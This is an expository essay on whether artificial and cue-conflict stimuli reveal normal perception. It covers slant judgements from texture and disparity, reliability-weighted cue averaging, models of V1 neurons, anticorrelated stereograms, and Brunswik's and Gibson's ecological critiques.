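# Natural and Artificial Stimuli in the Study of Perception, and What Cue-Conflict Tests Show

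## Cues, conflict stimuli and what counts as natural

In psychology, a cue is a part of the sensory input that carries information about some property of the world. The input usually contains several cues to the same property. A person looking at a tiled floor, for example, can judge how steeply it recedes from the way the tiles shrink towards the far wall and from the slight difference between the two eyes' views. The cues in an ordinary scene mostly agree, so watching people look at such a scene reveals little about which cues they use. Researchers therefore often build stimuli in which the cues disagree. Since the 1950s psychologists and neuroscientists have argued over whether such stimuli, and artificial stimuli in general, show how perception normally works or provoke some other kind of processing. The argument now extends to artificial neural networks, which researchers test with images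 that combine the shape of one object with the texture of another.

The word "cue" has no single technical meaning. Jones (2016), in *A tutorial on cue combination and Signal Detection Theory*, notes that a biochemist may count the output of each receptor as a cue, while a physiologist may count the firing rate of a neuron. Behavioural researchers typically define cues by features of the stimulus.

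### One surface, two slants

Slant is the angle by which a flat surface turns away from facing the viewer squarely. Hillis, Watt and colleagues (2004), in *Slant from texture and disparity cues*, measured how people judge it from two cues. One is texture, which looks smaller and more compressed in the far parts of a receding, evenly patterned surface than in the near parts. The other is binocular disparity, the difference between the two eyes' images. Four observers looked through mirrors at two screens, one for each eye. Together the screens showed a plane patterned with irregular cells and turned about a vertical axis, like a half-open door.

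Suppose the experimenter wants texture to indicate 30 degrees and disparity to indicate 36. The computer first works out how an evenly patterned plane at 30 degrees would look from a point midway between the eyes. It then projects that picture along the same lines of sight onto an imaginary plane at 36 degrees, marks where each line lands, and draws those marks as each eye would see them. The disparities between the two drawings are those of a plane at 36 degrees, but the pattern's cells shrink and flatten across the image as they would at 30. This is a conflict stimulus, one built so that two cues that normally agree indicate different things. If the same angle is used throughout, the cues agree and the result is a consistent stimulus, which serves as the baseline for the conflict stimulus.

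A painter could produce the same texture and disparity with a real board at 36 degrees by making the cells uneven in the right way. Texture indicates 30 degrees only if the pattern is assumed to be even. Landy, Banks and Knill (2011) point out in *Ideal-Observer Models of Cue Integration* that estimates from texture go wrong whenever a real surface violates that assumption.

On each trial, Hillis and colleagues showed one conflict stimulus and one consistent stimulus and asked which looked more slanted. The conflicts were 5 or 10 degrees, and in earlier work with similar stimuli, observers generally could not detect even the larger one. The experimenters adjusted the consistent stimulus over many trials to find the slant at which the two looked equal. Suppose the conflict stimulus has a texture slant of 30 degrees and a disparity slant of 36 degrees. If the match falls at 34.8 degrees, the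 percept lies four fifths of the way from the texture slant to the disparity slant, so disparity has a weight of 0.8 and texture a weight of 0.2. Measuring weights by shifting one cue slightly is called perturbation analysis.

Experimenters want to know how much people rely on each cue when they look at an ordinary surface. They infer, for example, that because disparity had a weight of 0.8 when the cues disagreed by six degrees, it has about that weight when the cues agree. Landy and colleagues acknowledge that observers might combine the cues by a different method if the conflicts exceed those that people meet in natural conditions. The measured weights would then describe only how people behave in the laboratory.

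Judgements of ordinary surfaces don't directly show which cues an observer uses, because the cues agree. When texture and disparity both indicate 30 degrees, an observer sees 30 degrees whether they use texture alone, disparity alone or any weighted average of the two. Experimenters can test this indirectly by measuring how finely people discriminate with each cue alone and then with both. If people do better with both than with the better single cue, Jones argues, they must be using both. But Jones also compared fourteen possible rules for reaching a judgement from two cues and found that quite different rules often predict nearly the same sensitivity, so measuring precision can show that people use both cues without showing how they use them.

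### Reliability and weighted averaging

Cues differ in how much their estimates scatter. The same texture gradient, seen twice, does not produce exactly the same estimate of slant, because the nervous system's measurement is noisy and the pattern itself carries only statistical information. A cue's reliability is one divided by the variance of its estimates. If estimates from texture have a standard deviation of 4 degrees, their variance is 16 and the reliability of texture is 1/16.

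Experimenters infer the scatter of these estimates from the just noticeable difference (JND), the smallest difference an observer detects at a set level of accuracy. Hillis and colleagues set the level at about 76 per cent correct, which makes the JND equal to the standard deviation of a single estimate in a task with two stimuli per trial. To measure texture alone, they had observers view the pattern with one eye. Disparity is harder to isolate, since a surface with no markings produces no usable disparity. They used 64 scattered dots and confirmed that observers with one eye closed could tell the slants of these displays apart only when the difference was at least ten times the normal threshold. Texture JNDs shrank as the slant grew and did not change with distance. Disparity JNDs grew with distance, because the same difference in depth produces a smaller disparity farther away.

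Weighted averaging turns these measurements into a prediction. Let S₁ and S₂ be the slants estimated from texture and from disparity, σ₁² and σ₂² the variances of the two estimates, and r₁ and r₂ their reliabilities. The combined estimate S is

S = w₁S₁ + w₂S₂, where w₁ = r₁/(r₁ + r₂) and w₂ = r₂/(r₁ + r₂),

and its variance σ² is

σ² = σ₁²σ₂²/(σ₁² + σ₂²).

The second formula is the same as adding the reliabilities, so the combined estimate scatters less than the estimate from either cue alone.

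For the surface described earlier, texture indicates 30 degrees with a standard deviation of 4, and disparity indicates 36 with a standard deviation of 2. The reliabilities are 1/16 and 1/4, so the weights are 0.2 and 0.8. The combined estimate is 0.2 × 30 + 0.8 × 36 = 34.8 degrees. Its variance is 16 × 4/20 = 3.2, a standard deviation of about 1.8. If the surface is moved away until disparity estimates also have a standard deviation of 4, the weights become equal, and the same conflict should look like 33 degrees. This is a strict test of the theory because the experimenter measures the scatter with single cues and must then predict, with no free parameters, where the percept will fall when both are present.

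The formulas rest on assumptions. Scarfe (2022) complains in *Experimentally disambiguating models of sensory cue integration* that experimenters rarely test them. One assumption is that the estimates are in common units. A disparity is a difference between two retinal images, and it becomes a slant in degrees only after scaling by the viewing distance, so averaging a raw disparity with a texture slant would be meaningless. Hillis and colleagues did test this assumption by asking observers to compare slants at different distances, and most observers took the distance into account.

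The estimates must also be unbiased, meaning right on average. Scarfe doubts that they generally are, citing large and repeatable errors in people's judgements of real environments. A cue can be reliable in the technical sense and still be wrong by the same amount every time, and giving such a cue more weight makes perception more precise but less accurate.

Independence means that, for a given true slant, an error in the texture estimate carries no information about the error in the disparity estimate. Most studies assume independence, or assume that any correlation is too small to matter. Finally, the errors should follow a Gaussian distribution (a bell curve). Angles fit it only approximately, because they wrap around at 360 degrees. Under these assumptions, no other unbiased rule gives a lower variance than weighted averaging, which is why the literature calls it "optimal". *Testing models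 of sensory cue integration with physiological measurements* (Scarfe, Horwood and Riddell, 2026) still describes contemporary models as weighting cues by reliability.

Rival rules can predict nearly the same results. An observer who ignores texture and relies on disparity alone sees the example surface at 36 degrees, with a standard deviation of 2. When the cues don't conflict, an observer who combines them is predicted to have the same percept, with a standard deviation of 1.8, so the experimenter can distinguish the two rules only by that small difference in variability. Scarfe simulated experiments of this kind with four observers, a typical number in the field. With one cue twice as variable as the other and 150 trials for each measured curve, the two rules could be distinguished only about a quarter of the time.

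A conflict helps here because 34.8 and 36 degrees are easier to separate, but the average judgement still can't show whether the observer combines the cues. An observer who used only texture on a fifth of the trials and only disparity on the rest would also average 34.8 degrees. The scatter would be about 3.5 degrees, however, whereas averaging the cues predicts 1.8. A convincing test of weighted averaging therefore has to check the formulas for both the percept and its variance.

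### What makes a stimulus artificial

"Artificial" covers several properties that people in this debate tend to treat as one. Speakers at the Vision Sciences Society's 2016 symposium *Artifice versus realism as an experimental methodology* described stimuli that combined these properties in quite different ways.

Some stimuli are artificial because they are simplified. Gratings (regular patterns of light and dark stripes) and spots of light on a plain background leave out nearly everything that a normal scene contains. Others are synthetic (generated by a computer) and need not be simple. At the symposium, David Brainard, who studies the colour appearance of objects, advocated physically accurate computer graphics as a middle course between real illuminated objects and simplified displays. Roland Fleming simulates flowing liquids and translucent wax because highly simplified stimuli do not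 look runny or translucent.

A stimulus can also be artificial because its cues conflict, even if no computer generated it. Landy and colleagues describe a 1993 experiment that used real objects under normal viewing. Buckley and Frisby wrapped textured card around wooden ridges and distorted the printed pattern, so that texture indicated one depth and the solid object another.

Some stimuli go beyond conflict and are physically impossible. An anti-correlated stereogram is a pair of images, one for each eye, in which every dot that is bright in one image is dark in the other. No surface produces such a pair. Jenny Read, whose laboratory studies depth vision in the praying mantis, proposed using such stereograms to test whether the insect's brain works by correlating the two eyes' images. The slant stimulus, with its cues of 30 and 36 degrees, is physically possible, because an unevenly patterned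 board would produce the same conflict.

Whatever a screen depicts, the eye focuses on the glass, the blur matches a flat surface, and the pixel grid may be visible. These cues all indicate a slant of zero, so even a consistent stimulus on a screen contains an unintended conflict. Hillis and colleagues put diffusers over their screens to weaken these cues. Buckley and Frisby's results suggest that the effect can be large. Texture and disparity both influenced perceived depth when the ridges were drawn on a computer display, but disparity dominated when the ridges were wooden. Landy and colleagues attributed the difference to focus, which indicated the same depth as disparity on the real ridges. The combined weight of the two cues there was about 0.95. In a follow-up experiment, observers looked through pinholes, which make everything about equally sharp, and their judgements of the real ridges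 resembled those of the ridges on the display.

Comparing a conflict stimulus with a consistent one does not reveal this problem, because the screen makes both look flatter by the same amount and so does not change the match between them. An experimenter can measure the relative weights of texture and disparity correctly without noticing that a third cue is affecting perception.

Photographs are hard to classify in this scheme. Rust and Movshon (2005), in *In praise of artifice*, use "natural stimuli" to mean photographs and films of natural scenes, as does much of neuroscience. A photograph keeps the shapes, shadows and textures of the real scene, but it is flat. *Distinct Visual Processing of Real Objects and Pictures of Those Objects*, a study of infants, lists what even a perfectly matched photograph lacks: depth from the two eyes, depth from the viewer's own movement, and agreement between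 the depth cues available to one eye and those that need two. If a photograph of a receding floor hangs squarely in front of the viewer, its texture indicates a steep slant while its disparity indicates none. By that measure, the conflict is far larger than any that Hillis and colleagues showed their observers.

Viewing conditions and tasks can be unnatural too. *How distinct sources of nuisance variability in natural images and scenes limit human stereopsis* reports experiments with stimuli sampled from natural scenes, but the patches covered only one degree of the visual field, and the observers performed a conventional laboratory task. So there is no single answer to whether artificial stimuli mislead. The slant stimulus is simplified and synthetic, contains a slight cue conflict, and is shown on a screen, and an objection to one of these properties may not apply to the others.

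Researchers still disagree about which stimuli to use. The organisers of another symposium, the Vision Sciences Society's *Model-optimized stimuli* (2025), said that a model built only on simple synthetic stimuli may fail in natural environments, while natural stimuli alone often leave it unclear which hypothesis an experiment tests. *Narrowing the gap between analytically convenient and naturalistic stimuli*, a 2026 perspective article, argues that the two camps share the goal of characterising a system across a substantial range of inputs while engaging its normal mechanisms.

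There are three main positions in this dispute. Rust and Movshon argue that artificial stimuli, designed to test specific hypotheses, should remain the main tool for finding out how vision works, and that natural images should be used to test the resulting models. Felsen and Dan argue in *A natural approach to studying vision* (2005) that natural stimuli are vital to finding out how vision works, because the goal is to understand how neural circuits process what an animal encounters. Landy, Maloney and colleagues argue in *Measurement and Modeling of Depth Cue Combination* (1995) that cue conflicts reveal normal cue use as long as they stay within the range of discrepancies found in natural scenes, and that results from larger conflicts should be interpreted with caution.

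## The case for artificial stimuli

Rust and Movshon object to using photographs and films as the main way to find out what a neuron does. They were answering Olshausen and Field, who argued the same year that simple stimuli had kept researchers from discovering much of what the visual cortex does. Vision evolved to process natural scenes, and both sides think a finished theory should predict how a neuron responds to any image, including natural ones.

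### Models as hypotheses

The dispute centres on the primary visual cortex, or V1, where visual signals first reach the cortex. Each V1 neuron responds to one small patch of the visual field, its receptive field. The early standard model treats the simplest of these neurons as a filter, a map of positive and negative weights laid over the patch. The model multiplies the brightness at each point by the weight there and adds up the results, and the neuron fires if the total passes a threshold. If the filter has a vertical stripe of positive weights with negative weights on either side, a bright vertical bar on the stripe gives a large total and a horizontal bar gives almost nothing.

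Other V1 neurons, called complex cells, respond to a pattern of the right orientation wherever it falls in the receptive field. The model of a complex cell has two filters, one with its stripes shifted by a quarter of a cycle, and it adds the squares of their outputs. A grating at position θ in its cycle produces outputs A cos θ and A sin θ, where A depends on the grating's contrast. Since A² cos² θ + A² sin² θ = A², the model's response is the same at every position.

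Rust and Movshon regard such a model as a hypothesis and the experiment as an attempt to find where it fails. Gratings suit this purpose because the experimenter can vary orientation, stripe width, contrast or speed while holding everything else fixed. If a horizontal grating produces no output from a neuron's filter, the model predicts that adding it to an effective vertical grating will not change the neuron's response. But physiologists found that a stimulus with no effect of its own can reduce the response to an effective one. They now explain this by gain control, which reduces a neuron's response as the surrounding contrast rises.

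By 2005 physiologists had corrected the early model in five ways. Describing many neurons takes more filters than the model allowed, and a more general rule for combining them. Three gain controls adjust responses to the light level, the contrast and the timing of other stimuli. Neurons adapt to contrast, so their responses depend on recent stimulation. Patterns outside the receptive field can suppress the response to patterns inside it. Over intervals shorter than about 50 milliseconds, the timing of spikes departs from the randomness that the early model assumed. According to Rust and Movshon, researchers found all five using synthetic stimuli such as bars and gratings, not natural ones.

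This record is weaker evidence than it looks. If nearly everyone in a field uses bars and gratings for forty years, those stimuli will produce nearly all the discoveries, whether or not they are the better tool. Still, simple stimuli repeatedly exposed serious faults in the accepted model, which is hard to reconcile with the charge that they had trapped the field. Rust and Movshon also say that nobody has shown a V1 response to natural stimuli that the corrected model fails to capture. But they admit that nobody could yet fit the whole corrected model to a single cell, so nobody had been able to look for such a response.

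### Tracing a response to its cause

In a photograph, a bright point usually has bright neighbours, and an edge in one spot usually continues into the next. These correlations make it hard to tell which part of the image a neuron responded to.

To find a neuron's filter, an experimenter can show thousands of random patterns and average the ones that came just before a spike. Suppose a neuron responds to the brightness at point A and ignores the neighbouring point B. If the brightness of each point is independent of the others, the average is, in suitable units, 1 at A and 0 at B. In photographs, the brightness at the two points might have a correlation of 0.9. The average is then 1 at A and 0.9 at B, so B looks almost as important as A although it has no effect on the neuron.

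For a neuron that only adds up its inputs, the correction is simple. The average equals the matrix of correlations multiplied by the true weights, so multiplying the average by the inverse of that matrix recovers those weights, 1 and 0. But V1 neurons do more than add. Rust and Movshon argue that for a system of unknown structure, the correction requires assumptions about the computation that the experiment was meant to reveal. They concede that it's hard to say how much this matters in practice, and say researchers should try it and see. The same difficulty led experimenters to set texture against disparity in the slant experiments.

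Some researchers use natural images without recording from neurons. They collect scenes and calculate which filters would encode them best, but the details of those filters depend on what counts as best. One group looks for a code in which few neurons are active at once, and another looks for one in which the neurons' outputs are statistically independent. Nobody knows which goal, if either, the brain's code satisfies, so Rust and Movshon conclude that such calculations give only a qualitative impression of the real mechanisms.

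### What a failed prediction shows

One study built models of V1 neurons from their responses to natural image sequences, and the models explained only a small fraction of the variance. Rust and Movshon attribute this to the kind of model used. Averaging the stimuli that precede spikes always amounts to fitting a particular model, even if it seems to assume none. In most cases that model is a variant of the early one, which lacks gain control, adaptation and suppression from outside the receptive field. These omissions could explain the poor fit, which critics of simple stimuli might otherwise take as a sign that V1 contains unsuspected mechanisms.

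Suppose a neuron's true response is its filter output divided by the local contrast, and that contrast varies tenfold during a film. A model that omits this division, a form of gain control that physiologists have known about for years, will predict the response badly. We should therefore expect a poor fit whether or not V1 has mechanisms still to be discovered. So the poor fit doesn't count against the corrected model, although that doesn't show the model is right. Rust and Movshon accept that until someone fits the full model, nobody can tell whether known or unknown mechanisms cause the errors.

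They then imagine that someone does fit the full model and that it still fails on natural scenes. The failure would show that something was missing, but not what, because a street scene differs from a grating in many ways at once. To find out, researchers would have to build stimuli that test one candidate mechanism at a time. They should use the structure of natural images to guide the design of these stimuli, and return to natural scenes to see whether the repaired model works.

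The argument of *In praise of artifice* applies once researchers have a model worth testing, as Rust and Movshon believe they do in V1. They allow that natural stimuli may be the best or only way to begin in higher cortical areas, where neurons have complex properties and nobody knows the circuitry.

### A model that passed on photographs and failed on gratings

Fourteen years later, Martinez-Garcia, Bertalmío and Malo (2019), in *In Praise of Artifice Reloaded*, gave a worked example of what can go wrong when a model's data come from natural images. They started with a large database of photographs degraded in many ways, such as by noise or compression, and people's ratings of the damage. A good model of vision should predict these ratings, because people rate an image worse when its distortion is easier to see.

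Their Model A passes an image through several stages that imitate the eye and the early visual system. The last stage has filters like those of V1, each tuned to one orientation and one spatial frequency (how finely spaced a pattern's stripes are). Leaving aside its sign, the response xᵢ of filter i is

xᵢ = eᵢ / (bᵢ + Σⱼ Hᵢⱼ eⱼ),

where eᵢ is the energy of the filter's own output, bᵢ is a constant, and Hᵢⱼ is the strength with which filter j suppresses filter i. If eᵢ is 12 and bᵢ is 2, then suppression of 2 leaves a response of 3, and suppression of 10 leaves a response of 1. In Model A, only filters with the same orientation and frequency suppress one another. After fitting on one twenty-fifth of the database, the model predicted people's ratings better than SSIM, a widely used measure of image quality.

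Martinez-Garcia and colleagues then tested the model on masking, in which one pattern makes another laid over it harder to see. Masking is strongest when the two patterns are alike, so fine stripes are harder to see on a background of fine stripes than on coarse ones. The model reproduced this effect correctly for coarse test patterns. For fine ones, its response fell by the same amount on either background, and anyone looking at the stimuli can see that this is wrong.

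Tests on the database had not revealed this error because the database contained no images for comparing different test frequencies on different backgrounds. Some of its distortions involve masking, but they are mixed with so many other effects that a model could score well without getting masking right.

The researchers also relied on the artificial patterns to fix the mistake. Model B lets filters of different frequencies and orientations suppress one another, but its first version, which kept most of Model A's settings, made the same mistake. One reason is that when bᵢ is large compared with the sum beside it in the formula, changing the suppression strengths makes little difference. Since each test pattern drives a known set of filters, the researchers could see which constants to lower and which influences to strengthen. After they made these changes by hand, Model B showed the right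 pattern of masking. Its predictions for the photographs were about as good as before, with no statistically significant difference in correlation.

So the ratings couldn't distinguish a model that predicted masking correctly from one that didn't. But the demonstration is limited, because Martinez-Garcia and colleagues checked for the right qualitative trend without fitting measured thresholds, and they tuned Model B on the same kind of pattern that they used to judge it. The problem is also partly due to this particular database. They mention another that controls the visibility of patterns added to natural images, and consider it better suited to fitting models of masking. They advise alternating between natural and artificial data when fitting a model.

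### Experiments that need not resemble life

The psychologist Douglas Mook defended artificial experiments more generally in *In Defense of External Invalidity* (1983). A finding has external validity if it holds outside the setting of the study. Critics often fault laboratory work for lacking this, and Mook replied that many experimenters never meant to generalise their findings to everyday life. They may be testing a theory's prediction about what should happen in the laboratory, and if the theory survives the test, they can then apply the theory outside the laboratory. They may also be showing that something can happen even if it rarely does, and they may even want conditions that have no counterpart in everyday life.

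Chow (1987), in *Science, Ecological Validity and Experimentation*, illustrates the case for artificial stimuli with Saul Sternberg's memory experiments from the 1960s. People memorised one, two or four digits, then saw a single digit and reported as fast as they could whether it belonged to the set. If people check all the memorised digits at once, set size should not affect reaction time. If they check the digits one by one and stop at a match, extra digits should slow "yes" answers half as much as "no" answers, because on average the match turns up about halfway through. If they always check the whole set one by one, extra digits should slow both answers equally. Hardly anyone does this task outside a laboratory, but its reaction times can distinguish between three theories that we can't tell apart by observing everyday remembering.

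Chow goes further than Mook and argues that resemblance to everyday life can weaken a test. Suppose a freeway is wet, either because it rained or because someone washed it. Wet streets in the next town resemble the wet freeway, but washing could explain them too. Wet leaves at the top of a ten-metre tree look nothing like a freeway, but they suggest rain rather than washing. An ordinary tiled floor is like the wet streets because its texture and disparity agree, so either cue could explain what an observer sees.

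Mook's defence covers experiments that test theories, but not claims that laboratory results generalise. A researcher who finds a weight of 0.8 for disparity in the laboratory needs separate evidence to say that people rely on disparity to that degree at home. Across psychology, the evidence that laboratory results generalise is mixed. Replication Index's *Social-Psychology Textbook Audit* (2019) cites Gregory Mitchell's 2012 review of 217 comparisons between laboratory and field results. Agreement varied by subfield, and social psychology effects were the most likely to reverse direction in the field.

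### Stimuli that no object could produce

Anticorrelated stereograms match bright dots in one eye to dark dots in the other, which makes them very unlike anything in everyday vision. They are informative because the standard model of binocular neurons makes a precise prediction about them.

Let L and R be the outputs of a neuron's left-eye and right-eye filters. The model adds them and squares the sum:

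(L + R)² = L² + R² + 2LR.

The first two terms each depend on one eye's image alone, so on average only 2LR changes with disparity. Reversing the contrast in the right eye turns R into −R, so the last term becomes −2LR. The curve relating response to disparity should therefore turn upside down without shrinking. In V1 the curve does turn upside down, but it also shrinks, which exposes a fault in the model that ordinary stereograms would not have revealed.

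Hibbard, Scott-Brown and colleagues (2014) point out in *Depth Perception Not Found in Human Observers* that V1 neurons respond reliably to the disparities in anticorrelated displays, although people see no depth in them. Researchers have used this mismatch to argue that seeing depth must depend on activity elsewhere in the brain. Brain imaging fits this view. *Receptive fields from single-neuron recording and MRI reveal similar information coding* (2025) reports that tuning for depth in these displays persists in early visual areas and is weaker in higher ones.

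In the traditional explanation, the brain must match each dot in the left eye's image with one of several possible dots in the right eye's, and only one pairing gives the true depth. On this account, an anticorrelated stereogram produces false matches, which V1 registers and later stages discard. Goncalves and Welchman (2017), in *"What Not" Detectors Help the Brain See in Depth*, proposed instead that the response to mismatches helps the brain see depth.

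A small neural network with 28 filters learned to judge whether patches of natural stereo images were near or far. It was right on 99 per cent of new natural images and did equally well on ordinary random-dot stereograms, though its training had included none. On anticorrelated stereograms it was right only 9 per cent of the time. Guessing would give 50 per cent, so the network was consistently reversing near and far. Its output units also showed the upside-down, shrunken curves of V1 neurons, though it had not been designed to produce them.

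Researchers can inspect every connection in a network, which they can't do in a brain. Goncalves and Welchman found that the anticorrelated displays hardly changed the activity of the filters that supported a given depth, but greatly increased the activity of the filters that counted against it. They call this use of contrary evidence "proscription". It is useful in ordinary scenes because, at any wrong depth, a bright feature in one eye will often line up with a dark one in the other, and each such mismatch is a reason to reject that depth. An anticorrelated stereogram puts the mismatches at the depth where matches should be, and so isolates a process that normally works alongside the detection of matches.

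This idea also explains the older puzzle of why people judge depth better in displays that mix dark and bright dots than in displays where the dots are all dark or all bright. When all the dots are alike, a wrong pairing looks like a match, but in a mixed display many wrong pairings join a dark dot to a bright one and count as evidence against the depth they imply. The network's advantage with mixed displays was very close to the human one.

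In a rival account, Jenny Read and Bruce Cumming proposed in 2007 that neurons which prefer different patterns in the two eyes reveal when other neurons are responding to a false match. Read calls these neurons "lie detectors" on the website Jenny Read Research. On that view, the depth signal itself comes from neurons that prefer the same pattern in both eyes at slightly different positions. When Goncalves and Welchman removed the seven filters closest to that description, their network's accuracy did not fall, whereas removing seven at random reduced it considerably. This result counts against the lie-detector account as a description of the network, but less certainly as a description of the brain, because the network learned one task from one set of images.

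Hibbard and Asher (2022), in *Robust natural depth for anticorrelated random dot stereogram for edge stimuli*, showed anticorrelated displays to three people in their first experiment. When the target was a circle inside a ring, the observers saw no reliable depth in brief presentations and weakly reversed depth in longer ones. When it was a rectangle meeting another along a straight edge, they tended to see depth in the normal direction. A system that simply inverted its output, as the network did, would have reversed the depth in both cases. Anticorrelated displays are therefore good for testing the early stages for which the model makes a definite prediction, but they are a much poorer guide to what people finally see.

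Goncalves and Welchman also departed from the order that Rust and Movshon recommend. They first trained their model on natural images, then used artificial stimuli to find out how it worked.

### Whether control changes the system

All these arguments assume that the visual system works the same way under controlled conditions as it does outside them. If it doesn't, an experimenter may precisely describe a way of working that occurs only in the laboratory. Felsen and Dan raise this objection, and the corrections to the V1 model support it. A neuron that adapts to contrast and whose gain depends on its surroundings is in a different state when the animal views a lone grating on a grey screen than when it looks at a hedge. At the Vision Sciences Society's 2016 symposium, Johannes Burge, who studies depth and motion perception, said that the field has many models, from the retina to behaviour,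 that account very well for artificial stimuli but generalise poorly to natural ones.

Defenders can reply that a model should describe such changes of state too. Experimenters found gain control and adaptation by varying the contrast, surroundings and recent history of artificial stimuli, and a model that includes these mechanisms can predict how the neuron will respond to the hedge. If the prediction is wrong, the final test on natural scenes will reveal the error. Burge himself reported that, in three tasks involving disparity, speed and motion in depth, the best rules for processing natural stimuli also predicted how people performed with classic artificial ones. That would be surprising if artificial displays switched people to a different kind of processing.

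However, the reply depends on the final test, which nobody could run with the full model in 2005. Passing that test would not be conclusive either, since Model A did well on a large set of photographs but still got masking wrong, because the photographs rarely involved the faulty mechanism. A test on natural scenes can reveal that laboratory conditions changed the system only if it includes situations in which the change would matter.

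## The case for natural stimuli

The value of a test on natural scenes depends on how the scenes are chosen. In *Perception and the Representative Design of Psychological Experiments*, the psychologist Egon Brunswik (1956) argued that experimenters should sample situations from the perceiver's surroundings, just as they sample people from a population.

### Cues as uncertain evidence

Brunswik started from the difference between what people need to know and what reaches their senses. Someone reaching for a cup needs to know its physical size, which Brunswik called a distal variable. The eye receives only an image of the cup, whose size on the retina is a proximal variable. Proximal cues are uncertain evidence about distal variables, since a large image may come from a large object or a near one.

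Brunswik measured how good a cue is by correlating it with the distal fact across many situations, which gave what he called the cue's ecological validity. Suppose a researcher measures 500 objects in people's homes and finds that the size of each object's image correlates 0.6 with its physical size. Image size then has an ecological validity of 0.6 as a cue to physical size in homes. This correlation describes the surroundings, so researchers can measure it without asking anyone to make a judgment. Brunswik called one such study psychological research without a subject. It measured how well the nearness of parts predicts that they belong to a single object that a person could handle. Reliability in the weighted-averaging model differs from ecological validity because it describes how much a perceiver's own estimates scatter.

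Every cue is sometimes missing or wrong, so perceivers have to learn to substitute one cue for another. Dhami, Hertwig and Hoffrage (2004), in *The Role of Representative Design in an Ecological Approach to Cognition*, describe how important Brunswik considered this ability, which he called vicarious functioning. If perception largely consists of such substitution, an experiment that leaves the observer only one usable cue prevents the process it is meant to study.

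### Sampling situations like people

Brunswik accused psychologists of a double standard. They worry whether forty students represent people in general, yet they may show all forty the same few lines and draw conclusions about objects in general.

Brunswik's alternative was representative design, which he tried in 1944. For four weeks an experimenter periodically followed a student through her daily routine, stopping her at random moments to ask the size of whatever she was looking at. The experimenter then measured the object, its distance and the size of its projection. They did this in 180 situations. Hoffrage and Hertwig quote Brunswik as saying that the sample might not represent life perfectly but was more varied than any laboratory design could hope to be.

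In such a sample, large objects tend to produce large images, so the student's estimates will correlate with both. Brunswik proposed to separate the two by calculation after the data were in. Let e be the estimate, b the physical size of the object and p the size of its projection. The partial correlation between e and p, with b held constant statistically, is

(r_ep − r_eb r_pb) / √((1 − r_eb²)(1 − r_pb²)).

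Suppose, with invented figures, that the estimates correlate 0.95 with physical size and 0.70 with projected size, and that the two sizes correlate 0.70 with each other. The partial correlation between the estimates and projected size, controlling for physical size, is then (0.70 − 0.665)/0.223, or about 0.16. The estimates correlated with projected size largely because projected size correlated with physical size.

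### What experimenters tie and untie

Brunswik described three ways in which ordinary experiments disturb the correlations among variables. He called one of them the artificial tying of variables. In the Galton bar experiment, for example, people compare the lengths of two lines at the same distance from the eye. Physical length and length on the retina are then perfectly correlated, so the results can't show which one people are judging.

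Experiments on size constancy, the tendency to see an object as the same size at different distances, avoid that problem. In one experiment, one line stood six times as far away as the other, so lines of equal physical length produced very unequal retinal images. Brunswik accepted that this experiment was crucial for deciding whether people see the retinal image or the object. But the experimenter had tied the variables together in one arbitrary way, so the result might depend on the particular sizes and distances.

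His third category, artificial untying, is the most relevant to cue conflicts. In artificial untying, the experimenter removes a correlation that exists in everyday life. In one of his own studies, people judged soldiers' personalities from photographs in which all the soldiers wore the same clothing and held the same posture. This removed clothing as an influence, but it also removed whatever relation normally exists between how people dress and what they are like.

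A factorial design deliberately removes the correlation between variables. If an experimenter combines texture slants of 0, 30 and 60 degrees with disparity slants of 0, 30 and 60 degrees and shows all nine combinations equally often, the correlation between the two slants is zero, whereas in ordinary rooms it is high. The cues agree in three of the nine displays and differ by 60 degrees in two. An observer who spends an hour with these displays has good reason to stop treating texture and disparity as evidence about the same thing. Brunswik's book has a section on depth cues that people acquire incidentally during systematic experiments, so he did not assume that an experiment leaves observers' habits unchanged.

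The objection is weaker against an experiment that keeps every conflict to 5 or 10 degrees while the slants vary widely, because this preserves most of the natural correlation between the cues. Brunswik himself accepted compromises. In a 1937 study of drawn faces, he and Lotte Reiter combined facial features factorially but left out the unrealistic combinations. Dhami and colleagues note that his experiments moved towards such hybrid designs, although he regretted that they would prove more popular than fully representative ones.

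### The replies of 1955

In 1955 *Psychological Review* published Brunswik's case together with replies from prominent psychologists. Ernest Hilgard argued that representative designs are no more foolproof than systematic ones (quoted by Dhami and colleagues). Leo Postman defended the search for general laws through controlled experiments.

The critics had a good point that correlations alone could not show how the student in the 1944 study judged size. She might have judged a chair correctly because she knew how big chairs are, without using any cue to its distance, and her estimates would still have correlated almost perfectly with physical size. Testing whether she used familiar size would require showing her a chair of the wrong size, which is a conflict stimulus. No calculation on the 180 situations could replace that test if every chair she saw was the usual size.

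But the replies did not resolve the double standard. A controlled experiment can establish what causes an effect in the displays the experimenter chose, but extending the result to objects in general still needs some justification. Mook's later defence of artificial experiments does not provide it either. Brunswik had little chance to develop his answer before he died in July 1955, aged 52. He had published one rejoinder, which Dhami and colleagues consider insufficient.

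### Gibson and the moving observer

James Gibson, the founder of another ecological school of perception, praised Brunswik in 1957 for seeing that experimenters can't solve the problems of perception by using situations that are convenient for the experimenter but atypical for the observer. He also called representative design an onerous demand. His own, more specific complaint in *The Ecological Approach to Visual Perception* (1979) was that vision researchers typically held the observer's head still and showed a brief or static picture. In ordinary life, people move their heads and bodies, and the resulting changes in the light reaching their eyes carry a great deal of information.

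A board with an uneven pattern appears to have the wrong slant when seen with one stationary eye. If the observer steps sideways, the near parts of the board shift across the view more than the far parts, by amounts that depend on the real slant. The ambiguity of texture as a cue therefore comes partly from the chin rest that keeps the observer's head still. Gibson concluded that moving observers can pick up information that specifies the layout of their surroundings without having to weigh uncertain cues, whereas Brunswik thought the uncertainty was in the world itself.

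Gibson's argument shows that a static display removes useful information, but not how much people rely on it. To find out, an experimenter would have to remove that information or set it against another cue.

### Neurons that do not add

Neuroscientists took up the argument in 2005, when Bruno Olshausen and David Field argued in *How Close Are We to Understanding V1?* that researchers had overestimated their knowledge of the primary visual cortex because of how they selected neurons and stimuli. A physiologist lowering an electrode tends to notice neurons that fire vigorously and overlook quiet ones. The physiologist then chooses bars or gratings that make a neuron fire and describes the neuron by its response to them. A neuron that responds only to something more complicated may never enter the sample.

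Olshausen and Field roughly estimated how much of V1 was understood. They supposed that physiologists had characterised about 40 per cent of its neurons and that models explained 30 to 40 per cent of the variance in those neurons' responses to natural stimuli, which multiplies to 12 to 16 per cent. Nastase, Goldstein and Hasson (2020), in *Keep it real*, quote the estimate as 10 to 20 per cent of how V1 works under normal conditions. The share of neurons characterised is a guess about neurons that nobody had studied, and the variance explained depends on the models, which, as Rust and Movshon objected, left out mechanisms that physiologists already knew about. Still, better models of the selected neurons can't fix the problem of how those neurons were selected.

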